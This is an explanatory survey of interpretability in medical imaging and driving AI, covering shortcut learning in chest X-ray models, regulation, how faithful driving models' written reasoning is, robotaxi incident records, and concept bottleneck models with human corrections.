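In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the image representation of MedCLIP, a model that learned from X-rays and medical text. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.028 is much smaller than the 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

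But the two gaps may not be comparable. The study's patient counts suggest that the first score compares sick and healthy patients who all have drains. If so, detecting drains would not help to tell them apart, and a model could rely heavily on drains and still show a small gap. Some of the drain labels were also wrong. Another network labelled the drains in healthy patients, and it missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers checked by eye. They cite earlier work in which six models of this type did better on X-rays with drains.

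Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, tested a different shortcut by using an image generator to add a single disease to a normal X-ray and measuring how a model's scores for other diseases changed. All four models, two of them foundation models, gave higher scores to diseases that the researchers had not added. In one foundation model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. In the other, Ark+, adding a lung mass raised scores across the tested diseases by 20 to 58 points.

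Some of these increases may have been correct, because radiologists found that the generator often also added an enlarged heart, in 35% to 50% of images for most of the requested diseases. The edits could also have changed the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that images from RoentGen, the generator on which RoentMod builds, differed so much in contrast from real X-rays that a network trained only to detect contrast could separate them almost perfectly. RoentMod starts from a real X-ray, so its images may differ less. A useful control would be to pass a normal X-ray through the generator without adding a disease.

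Adding the edited images to the training data reduced the effect and improved accuracy, including for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals. However, each edited image had only one intended disease, and this introduced a weaker shortcut by which the new network tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that even if a probe can identify the hospital from a model's representation, the model may not be using that information as a shortcut. Removing such information can also do harm, since the type of scanner may be related to how ill the patient is.

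Developers can remove some shortcuts from the images before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that completely removed text and other annotations from 88.5% of test images, while another 8.9% had none. A network that had learned to recognise the direction of the X-rays from unedited images became less accurate when the text was removed. Networks trained without the text did well on images with or without it. The tool removes markers, but not the differences in contrast and sharpness that Zhang and colleagues studied.

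### Interpretable models or validated performance?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not use a black-box model for high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. She wrote that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. She also argued that a model can often be made interpretable without losing accuracy. If many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one may be simple enough to understand. The evidence for this is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and weaker for images, where the inputs are pixels.

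The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite view in the same year. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and convincing theories have led them to adopt treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London therefore wanted rigorous evidence that a system is accurate for a specific use, which he thought could matter more than an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021. They argued that current methods cannot reliably explain a single prediction to a doctor, who has to guess what a bright area on a heat map means. They still considered explanations useful to developers looking for faults.

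A supporter of Rudin could reply that a pill is the same in every hospital, while the images a classifier receives depend on scanners, staff and patients, so validation may not last. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney et al., 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier with an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another set from the same institution, covering a longer, overlapping period. A supporter of London could answer that this is a reason to keep testing, and that an interpretable model would need the same tests.

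In the COVID-19 case, validation did much of the work. The drop from 0.992 to 0.76 showed that something was wrong before anyone had explained a single prediction. Better data also solved much of the problem without an interpretable model. Zhang and colleagues compared a network trained on COVIDx, a public dataset with contrast and sharpness shortcuts, with one trained on positive and negative cases from the same hospitals and period:

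| Training data | AUROC, own source | AUROC, three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Same hospitals and period | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

The network that scored worse on internal tests did much better on all the external ones. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases. They had found that better data mattered far more than a new network design.

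Validation alone would still have left two problems. It would not have shown the developers that they needed to examine markers and shoulders to repair the data. A network can also pass validation by using a shortcut that works everywhere. DeGrave gives the example of a network that recognises that a patient is elderly and predicts COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people. Suppose a doctor, who already knows the patient's age, estimates the odds of COVID-19 at 1 to 4 before considering it, and age doubles them to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If the network's positive result reflects only age but the doctor takes it as new evidence and doubles the odds again, the estimate rises to 50%, which is too high even if the network is as accurate as validation indicated.

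Rudin's approach might have made the error easier to see. If a model had to predict "haziness in both lungs" before predicting COVID-19, a radiologist could compare the haziness prediction with the image. But if its developers had trained it on the same two sources, it could have learned to predict haziness from the markers, because haziness would also have been more common in the online collection. The radiologist would notice this only by checking the haziness prediction against every image.

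The case therefore supports testing at other hospitals and running experiments to find shortcuts, such as swapping markers, much more than it supports requiring an explanation for every prediction. DeGrave and colleagues called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, but they demonstrated its value only for auditing a model. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that use. Oakden-Rayner's chest-drain study also shows that an expert can find a shortcut by reviewing errors, without any explanation of the network.

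### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device. Some other decision-support software is exempt if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but image analysis software does not qualify.

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The agencies ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended that manufacturers also describe the model, its data, its known limitations and its performance in relevant groups of patients. Both documents are recommendations, and neither makes an interpretable model a condition of approval. Reporting results by group could reveal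 a problem like the one with chest drains, but only if the manufacturer thinks to separate patients with drains from those without.

The EU's AI Act goes further. It treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment under EU device law, as diagnostic software generally does. Developers must check their training data for biases and make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits and override it. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of model or explanation. Of these requirements, checking the data could have caught the COVID-19 problem earliest, since the separate sources were visible before training began.

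These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment had postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety laws, and to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring software. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed applying the requirements to medical devices mainly through device law instead of directly through the Act.

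The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers only systems with uses that the Act lists, which include emergency triage but not diagnostic imaging in general. The Act would therefore not give this right to a patient whose X-ray goes through an ordinary diagnostic classifier.

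## Can the decisions of end-to-end driving systems be explained?

The decisions of end-to-end driving systems can be explained only in part. If a driving system records named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, engineers and crash investigators can check them. A network that turns camera images directly into steering has no such quantities. Some newer networks write out reasons before they plan a path, but in tests those reasons were a poor guide to what determined the path.

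### How driving differs from classifying one image

A driving network's mistakes change the images it receives next, unlike a chest X-ray classifier's. If it steers slightly too far to the right, the next camera frame shows the road from further right. Training only on good human driving provides few such views, so the network's next command is more likely to be wrong too. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, who built a steering network at the chipmaker NVIDIA, warn in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that a car trained this way slowly drifts off the road.

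Nobody also has time to check the reasons for each decision while the car is moving. NVIDIA's network processed 30 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in one second. Explanations are therefore mainly useful to engineers looking for faults, investigators after a crash, and regulators deciding whether a system may stay on the road.

### Modules, a single network, or a few named quantities

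Older driving systems divide the work between separate modules for perception and planning. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) cites Boss, a robot car from Carnegie Mellon University, as an example of a system that relies on recognising features chosen by people, such as lane markings and pedestrians. If such a car hits a pedestrian, an investigator can ask whether the perception module missed the person or the planning module chose a bad path. *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers modular systems better suited to such forensic analysis, although one failing module can compromise the whole system.

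NVIDIA's 2016 network has no such division. It takes an image from one camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, so a bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 and a straight road gives 0. Training adjusted about 250,000 weights to minimise the squared difference between the network's output and the human driver's command. To teach the network to recover from drift, Bojarski and colleagues added images from two side cameras and artificially shifted and rotated views. They labelled each one with the command that would return the car to its proper position in two seconds.

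On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. If each takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, a person took over about every five minutes.

The network's first two layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road, although nobody had labelled road edges. This is encouraging, but it comes from one example image and doesn't show how later layers used the outline. Bojarski and colleagues also write that they can't cleanly separate the layers that extract features from those that control the car. After a crash, an investigator therefore couldn't determine whether perception or control had failed.

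Steering commands can also be ambiguous as training labels. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015), in *DeepDriving*, point out that some drivers behind a slow car follow it, while others pass it on the left or right. If half the drivers steer at −0.02 and half at +0.02, the prediction that minimizes squared error is 0, which would steer straight into the slow car.

Chen and colleagues therefore chose a middle course. Their network looks at an image from a racing game and predicts 13 named quantities, including the car's angle to the road, its distances to the lane markings and the distance to the next car in each lane. A short hand-written program then drives the car from these numbers. Its steering rule is

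steering = C × (angle − d/w)

where d is the distance from the centre of the lane, w is the width of the road and C is a coefficient that depends on driving conditions. Suppose the car is 0.4 metres left of the centre on a road 8 metres wide, so d/w is 0.05. If the car points straight along the road, the angle is 0 and the rule gives −0.05C, which steers it back to the right. If it already points back towards the centre by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, the two terms cancel and the wheel stays straight.

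When this car leaves its lane, an engineer can compare the predicted distances with the true ones. If they match, the fault is in the program, not the network. On test tracks, the predicted distances were off by an average of about 0.16 metres for the markings of the current lane and 4.7 metres for the car ahead.

The system drove in the game without collisions, whereas a network that Chen and colleagues trained to steer directly in traffic often hit the cars ahead. However, they trained the direct network on about 80,000 images and the system on 484,815, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

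The readable step also limits what the car can do. None of the 13 quantities represents a pedestrian or a traffic light, because the racing game didn't require it, though driving in a city would. The part that turns pixels into these quantities is still opaque, as in a concept bottleneck model.

### Braking because the brake light is on

A network that imitates a driver can treat an effect of the driver's decision as its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which the camera images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on.

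This rule can look excellent on recorded driving. Suppose a recording has ten frames a second, and once a minute the driver brakes for three seconds because of a pedestrian. The light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal and goes off one frame after the driver releases it. "Brake if the light is on" is then wrong in two of every 600 frames, which makes it 99.7% accurate.

On the road, the same rule never brakes at all. Let a_t be 1 if the car brakes in frame t and 0 if it doesn't. Because the light shows the previous action, the rule is

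a_t = a_{t−1}

In the recording, a_{t−1} is the action of a driver who has seen the pedestrian. When the network drives, a_{t−1} is its own previous action, which starts at 0 and therefore stays at 0 no matter what is in front of the car.

More input can make a driving network worse. If the camera view includes the dashboard's brake light, the network can learn to brake when the light is on instead of learning from the road. Covering the dashboard removes this shortcut. Testing on recordings from another city wouldn't expose the fault, because a human driver controlled the light there too, so it appears only when the network itself drives.

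The brake light is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in experiments. They trained networks to imitate an expert at video games and added a digit to the screen that showed the previous action. In Pong, the added digit helped the network predict the expert's moves but made it play worse. They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks to drive in the game Grand Theft Auto V and gave only one of them the car's recent path:

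| Input | Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information fitted the recordings better but drove worse, as expected from causal confusion. The results don't show directly that it was copying earlier actions, and the collision counts varied widely. A follow-up, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), calls this copying the "copycat problem" and describes it as widespread.

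De Haan and colleagues propose an experimental remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs switched off, let it act with different subsets switched on, and keep the inputs associated with good results. In Pong, a second network compressed each screen into 30 numbers. These have about a billion (2³⁰) subsets, so the researchers estimated a score for each number instead of trying every subset. The method kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the digit.

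The remedy works best when each number stands for one thing. In a simple control task, randomly rotating the coordinates made the results worse, so hidden representations' freedom to rotate is a practical obstacle. The researchers did not test the remedy on driving, where trying out bad subsets on a real road would be dangerous.

### Training with human reasons

Human explanations might help a network learn the right causes. For the BDD-X dataset, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues asked online workers to watch 6,984 dashcam videos as if they were driving instructors, and to write what the driver did and why. The researchers acknowledge that these reasons are observers' rationalisations, since the workers couldn't know what the drivers were thinking.

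The researchers first trained a network to predict acceleration and changes of course. They then froze it and trained a second network to write explanations, so the workers' reasons could not affect how the first network drove. To connect the two, they trained the second network to attend to the same image regions as the first. Judges rated 66.0% of this version's explanations as correct, compared with 64.0% without the connection, a difference of five video clips out of 250. The judges rated whether the explanation suited the video, so their ratings measured plausibility rather than faithfulness.

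Xu and colleagues used human reasons to train the driving decision itself. Their dataset, BDD-OIA, contains 22,924 clips of busy streets. Workers labelled them with four possible actions and 21 reasons, such as "traffic light is green". One network predicts both from the last frame of a clip, with the loss

L = L_action + λ L_reason

With λ = 0, the network learns only from the actions. With λ = 1, the reasons count as much as the actions. The F1 scores, for which 1 is perfect, were:

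| λ | Forward | Stop or slow down | Left | Right | All actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.419 | 0.568 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.781 | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.734 |

Training the network to predict reasons as well improved its prediction of every action, especially left turns, one of the rarer actions. This is good evidence that reasons are useful as extra labels, but it doesn't show that the network bases its actions on them. The network computes actions and reasons side by side from the same hidden representation, so it could output "stop" and "the light is red" even if something else had led to "stop". Its F1 score for the reasons was only 0.422. The network also never drove, so the test leaves out how its actions would affect what it sees next, which causes problems on the road.

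Some of the labels are also wrong. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a scene labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) removed duplicates and images with missing labels, which left 11,300 images, about half the original number.

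### Does the reasoning text govern the path?

Newer models generate a written explanation before planning a path. The model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a short one from the images of several cameras, then uses both the images and the text to plan a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning accuracy in difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path, and 35% fewer departures from the road in simulation. Part of the training rewarded agreement between the text and the path, which NVIDIA says improved that agreement by 37%.

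However, reasoning text can improve training without determining the path the model plans. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning text from its models barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them sharply. This heavy reliance on the car's own motion could be a sign of causal confusion, although any planner needs to know the car's speed.

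Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested finished models by editing their text. If a model had written that it would move right around a stopped truck, for example, they changed "right" to "left" and had it plan again from the same images. They measured the average distance between the old and new paths, then subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase produced. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras:

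| Model | Decision in text changed | Text deleted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |

Changing the decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. Deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. A false reason can therefore change this model's path, but the model plans much the same path with no reason at all. AutoVLA, a model from another group, was more sensitive to the presence of text than to its content.

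The researchers also checked whether unedited text matched the path. When AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. The path matched the text in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both about what chance would give. The measure may overcount mismatches, because a car that moves slightly left around a truck can still end up further right if the road bends that way.

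The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its path doesn't show that the text is faithful either. The two may match because both depend on the same images, even if the text doesn't determine the path.

NVIDIA's training for consistency may have helped somewhat. According to Manalu and colleagues, Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested was not. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to more kinds of edits, but the directions in its text were no more reliable.

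Knowing which objects matter is a separate skill from planning a path. At a green light, the light matters now, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would matter after stepping out, and a parked car may not matter at all. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such distinctions. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than guessing. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict more accurate paths, though a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate relationship.

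The reasons used for training can also be guesses, as in BDD-X. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) notes that the same motion can have different causes, and it infers a reason afterwards from the scene and the recorded path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) surveys a shift away from reasoning in words. For instance, the model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reasons in proposed movements and predicted states of the scene. These steps are closer to the final path, but a passenger or investigator can't simply read them.

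### What investigators can learn from cars on the road

NVIDIA says the industry is increasingly adopting end-to-end designs, and Tesla has called its own driving software end-to-end since 2024. Public documents from official inquiries contain little about the networks inside the cars. They mostly describe the cars' behaviour and whatever readable records the company can supply.

Such a record helped to explain one of several incidents in which Waymo robotaxis passed stopped school buses. According to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped on January 12, 2026, for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing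 school bus*, 2026). Because the exchange was in words, investigators could see that the assistant had made a mistake, but the exchange doesn't explain why the car's software sent the question.

The wider pattern of school bus violations is harder to explain. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 17, 2025. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after the fix, and the agency still wants to establish their cause (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). The count doesn't prove that the fix was useless, because the period after it included most of a school year. Waymo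 says it has received no citations since March.

Records of what a car detected can answer some questions after a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Investigators can compare this account with video. But a record of detections doesn't explain why the car was driving at 17 mph past a school with children nearby, which may have been the more important decision. NHTSA is examining how the cars are intended to behave near schools.

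Tesla's Cybercab, which entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, has no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a passenger who saw a worrying explanation couldn't take over. NHTSA (2026) is reviewing the technical data that Tesla used to certify the car. In October, NHTSA (2026) also began evaluating a petition which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner provided three links to videos as evidence.

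A video can show that a car was speeding, but not whether its network missed the speed limit sign or had learned from human drivers to ignore such signs. An engineer who also has access to the network could find out by rerunning it on the recorded frames with the sign removed or made more prominent, and comparing the planned speeds.

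## What changes when a network is trained on concept labels?

Training on concept labels makes a network better at predicting the named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, people can also correct those predictions and recompute the class. In the first large comparison, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays, but reduced it by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on bird photographs. Some later designs are more accurate, partly because they give the class predictor information beyond the named concepts.

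### Three ways to train the model

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The concept predictor g turns an image x into a list of concept values c, and the class predictor f computes the class y from this list alone:

c = g(x), y = f(c)

In the models of Koh and colleagues, g ends in a layer with one unit per concept, 112 in the bird model and 10 in the knee model. The bird model's f computes one weighted sum per species, while the knee model's f is a small three-layer network.

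Let x_i be a training image, c_ij its label for concept j and y_i its class label. L_C is the loss for a concept and L_Y the loss for the class. Independent training fits the two functions separately:

g: minimise Σ_i Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij)

f: minimise Σ_i L_Y(f(c_i), y_i)

Here f learns from the correct concept labels, but in use it receives the predictions of g, mistakes included. Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the predictions of g:

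f: minimise Σ_i L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i)

If g often misses small bone spurs, f can now learn to rely more on the joint space. Joint training fits both functions at once:

f and g: minimise Σ_i [L_Y(f(g(x_i)), y_i) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_ij)]

In joint training, errors in the class prediction also change g, so the concept predictions can drift away from their labels if this makes the class prediction more accurate. The weight λ controls how much the concept loss counts towards the total loss. Suppose one set of network weights has a class loss of 0.20 and a total concept loss of 3, while another has losses of 0.25 and 2. With λ = 0.01 the total losses are 0.23 and 0.27, which favours the first set and its more accurate class predictions. With λ = 1 they are 3.20 and 2.25, which favours the second set and its more accurate concept predictions. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect and the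 result is a standard end-to-end network. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

### What the bottleneck costs

Koh and colleagues compared the three schemes with a standard network, and with a network that predicts the concepts as an extra task. They used λ = 0.01 for the birds and λ = 1 for the knees. The knee error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3:

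| Training | Bird species error | Knee grade error | Can a person correct concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (class labels only) | 17.5% | 0.441 | No |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 | Yes |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 | Yes |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 | Yes |
| Concepts as an extra task | 16.2% | 0.425 | No |

The sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard network on the knee data, and the independent model was about as accurate as the standard network. All three bottleneck models were less accurate than the standard network on the bird data.

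The extra-task network predicts the concepts and the class in parallel, like the driving network that predicted actions and reasons together. Changing one of its concept predictions therefore does not change the predicted class.

This network had the lowest error on birds, so the concept labels were useful. The narrow layer did no harm either, since removing the standard network's own 112-unit layer only changed its error from 17.5% to 17.3%. The loss of accuracy therefore came from computing the species from the named attributes alone. The independent and sequential models got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, or almost four per photograph on average. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) found that species errors rise quickly with the number of wrong attributes, by 25% for the first one.

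Concept labels can also reduce the number of images needed. With about a quarter of the knee data, the sequential model matched the standard network trained on all of it. However, labelling a quarter of the 21,340 training X-rays with ten concepts and a grade each takes about 58,700 labels, nearly three times as many as grading the full set. Using fewer images but requiring more labels makes sense if new patients are hard to find and a radiologist is already looking at each image. On the bird images, the joint model was only slightly better than the standard network when data were scarce.

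Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which both functions are linear. They compare excess error, meaning error above the lowest achievable, as the number of training images becomes very large:

excess error (independent) / excess error (standard) ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here d is the number of input values in the image, k is the number of concepts, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the class and in the concepts. With 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and σ_C² one tenth of σ_Y², the bound is (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1, or 0.1. If the two variances are equal, it rises to about 0.5. Training on concepts therefore helps most when the concepts are few and reliable. The result assumes that the class depends on the image only through the listed concepts, which is often untrue of real images.

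### Birds on the wrong background

Koh and colleagues tested whether concept labels change what a network relies on, which accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training images, each species always appeared in its own type of place, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. In the test images, they reassigned the places, so the cuckoos might be in coffee shops.

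The standard network misclassified 62.7% of these test images, compared with 48.2% for both the joint and independent models and 49.6% for the sequential model. This is probably because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so black wings appear in many places and the network is less likely to associate them with any one place.

The bottleneck models still misclassified nearly half the birds, and the way the labels were made may have contributed. Every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so in the training images the type of place predicted every attribute perfectly. A network could have learned to predict a black bill from a forest path. Koh and colleagues say the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use.

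The paper does not report this test for the extra-task network, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the concept labels and how much from forcing the decision through them.

### Diagnosis from a tissue map

A change of scanner can cause problems similar to a change of background. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, describe a clinical system that deals with this through an intermediate step people can read, although that step is a picture instead of a list of concepts. Their first network turns a three-dimensional scan of the retina into several tissue maps, each a possible reading of which tissue is where. A second network receives only these maps and outputs probabilities for diagnoses and referral decisions.

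The system came from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Google's DeepMind. *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment*, an editorial in EBioMedicine, describes four levels of referral, from urgent to observation only. According to the editorial, the system covers more than 50 eye conditions and performs as well as or better than clinical experts.

A doctor can check the map against the scan to see whether the network has marked the tissue in the right place, which is easier than verifying a single number for "fluid present". But the second step is also a neural network, and the map doesn't show how that network weighs the different tissues.

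De Fauw and colleagues report that the two-step design made it much quicker to adapt the system to another type of scanner. A new scanner changes how tissue looks in the scan but not what a correct tissue map means, so the second network can keep what it has learned about disease and only the first has to adapt.

### Changing a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with another value and recomputes the class. Suppose the class predictor for knees is

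severity = 0.5 + 1.2 × narrowing + 0.8 × spurs

and the concept predictor gives a narrowing of 1 and no spurs. The severity is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7. A radiologist who can see a bone spur on the X-ray changes "spurs" from 0 to 1, and the severity becomes 2.5.

This shows exactly how the model's output depends on its spur prediction. A probe on a standard network can't show this because it only reads a concept.

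The calculation does not show that growing a spur would make the patient's arthritis 0.8 grades worse, or that removing one would make it better. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could accompany severe arthritis regularly enough for a model to predict the grade from it, even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis. In that case, treating the swelling would not change the arthritis, even though correcting the model's swelling value could improve its prediction.

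The calculation also doesn't show why the network missed the spur. If the image was blurred, the narrowing value may be wrong too, but correcting the spur value leaves it at 1. Some newer designs use the relationships between concepts to update the other values after one is corrected.

### How much do corrections help?

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by using the dataset's labels to correct the model's predicted concepts. On knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but did not test this with radiologists.

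The effect of corrections depended on the training scheme. The independent model was slightly worse without corrections but the best once all ten concepts were correct, as expected, because its class predictor had learned from correct labels. A joint model with λ = 0.01 on the knees became slightly worse after corrections. Its units had drifted away from the concepts, so the true values no longer matched the kind of input its class predictor had been trained on. Corrections also helped less when a single weighted sum, like the readable formula above, replaced the three-layer class predictor. The researchers could not explain why.

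In the bird experiments, each question to a simulated expert covered a whole group of attributes, such as all the wing colours. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after the expert had answered questions about several groups. When Shin and colleagues corrected every attribute, the error fell to zero.

That perfect score is largely due to the majority vote within each species, which makes a complete, correct list of attributes enough to identify the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin images that medical experts had labelled in detail, the error was still about 29% after Shin and colleagues had corrected every concept. In their tests on artificial data, full correction removed all errors when the model had every relevant concept, but left an error of about 13% when half of the concepts were missing.

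The majority vote can even make a truthful correction harmful. Most photographs of black terns show black underparts, but some show white underparts. The vote gives all of them the training label "black underparts". The model can then identify a white-bellied tern correctly while wrongly predicting that its underparts are black. If a person corrects that prediction to white, the model may switch to the wrong species.

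Another common practice, which Koh and colleagues also followed, is to set attributes to zero when the relevant part of the bird isn't visible. Shin and colleagues tested this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every attribute correctly, so interventions should have changed nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original level, because setting the attribute to zero treats "wing not visible" as "wing not black".

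### Which concept should a person check?

An expert's time is limited, so it matters which concepts the expert checks first. Shin and colleagues compared a random order with one that starts with the concepts whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50%. Halving the error on birds took 43 corrections in random order and 12 in order of uncertainty. The advantage was smaller when whole groups of attributes were corrected together, with 11 of the 28 groups needed in random order and 7 in order of uncertainty. Correcting by group is more realistic, since someone who checks a bird's wing colour settles all the wing-colour attributes at once.

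A concept can be uncertain without being important. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore scored each concept on three things:

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Influence is the expected change in the probability of the currently predicted class. Cost reflects how hard the question is. For chest X-rays, the researchers set it to 1, 3 or 10, depending on how much expertise an answer requires. The program asks about the concept with the highest score, recomputes the scores and repeats this until the budget runs out. The researchers chose α, β and γ on separate validation data.

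This measure of influence can miss an important question because increases and decreases in probability cancel out. Suppose the model gives "song sparrow" a probability of 0.6 and a striped breast a probability of 0.5. Confirming the striped breast would raise the probability of "song sparrow" to 0.9, and ruling it out would lower it to 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the measured influence is zero. The uncertainty term may still rank the question first. Shin and colleagues tested a measure that averages the size of the change regardless of direction, and on the skin images it was the best of the measures that don't require knowing the answers in advance.

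Chauhan and colleagues found that their method for ordering questions beat a fixed order on birds, chest X-rays and knee X-rays. The size of the gain is less clear, because the paper reports 5–10% after five questions in its summary and 20–25% in its results section. The method could still improve, since an ordering that used the true class to pick the best question did noticeably better.

Their examples also reveal a problem with simulated experts. For one bird, the program requested the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. These requests were sensible because the network couldn't find the answers in the photograph, but a person looking at the same photograph couldn't find them either. The simulated expert could answer because it used the species' list of attributes. In practice, getting this information would require another photograph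 or, in medicine, another test.

### When the expert makes mistakes

Experts can also give wrong answers. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, added an option to "defer" to every concept prediction and to the class prediction, which hands that decision to a person. Ideally, training would minimise the sum of these costs over all decisions:

| Who decides | Cost if correct | Cost if wrong |
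|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 1 |
| Person | q | 1 + q |

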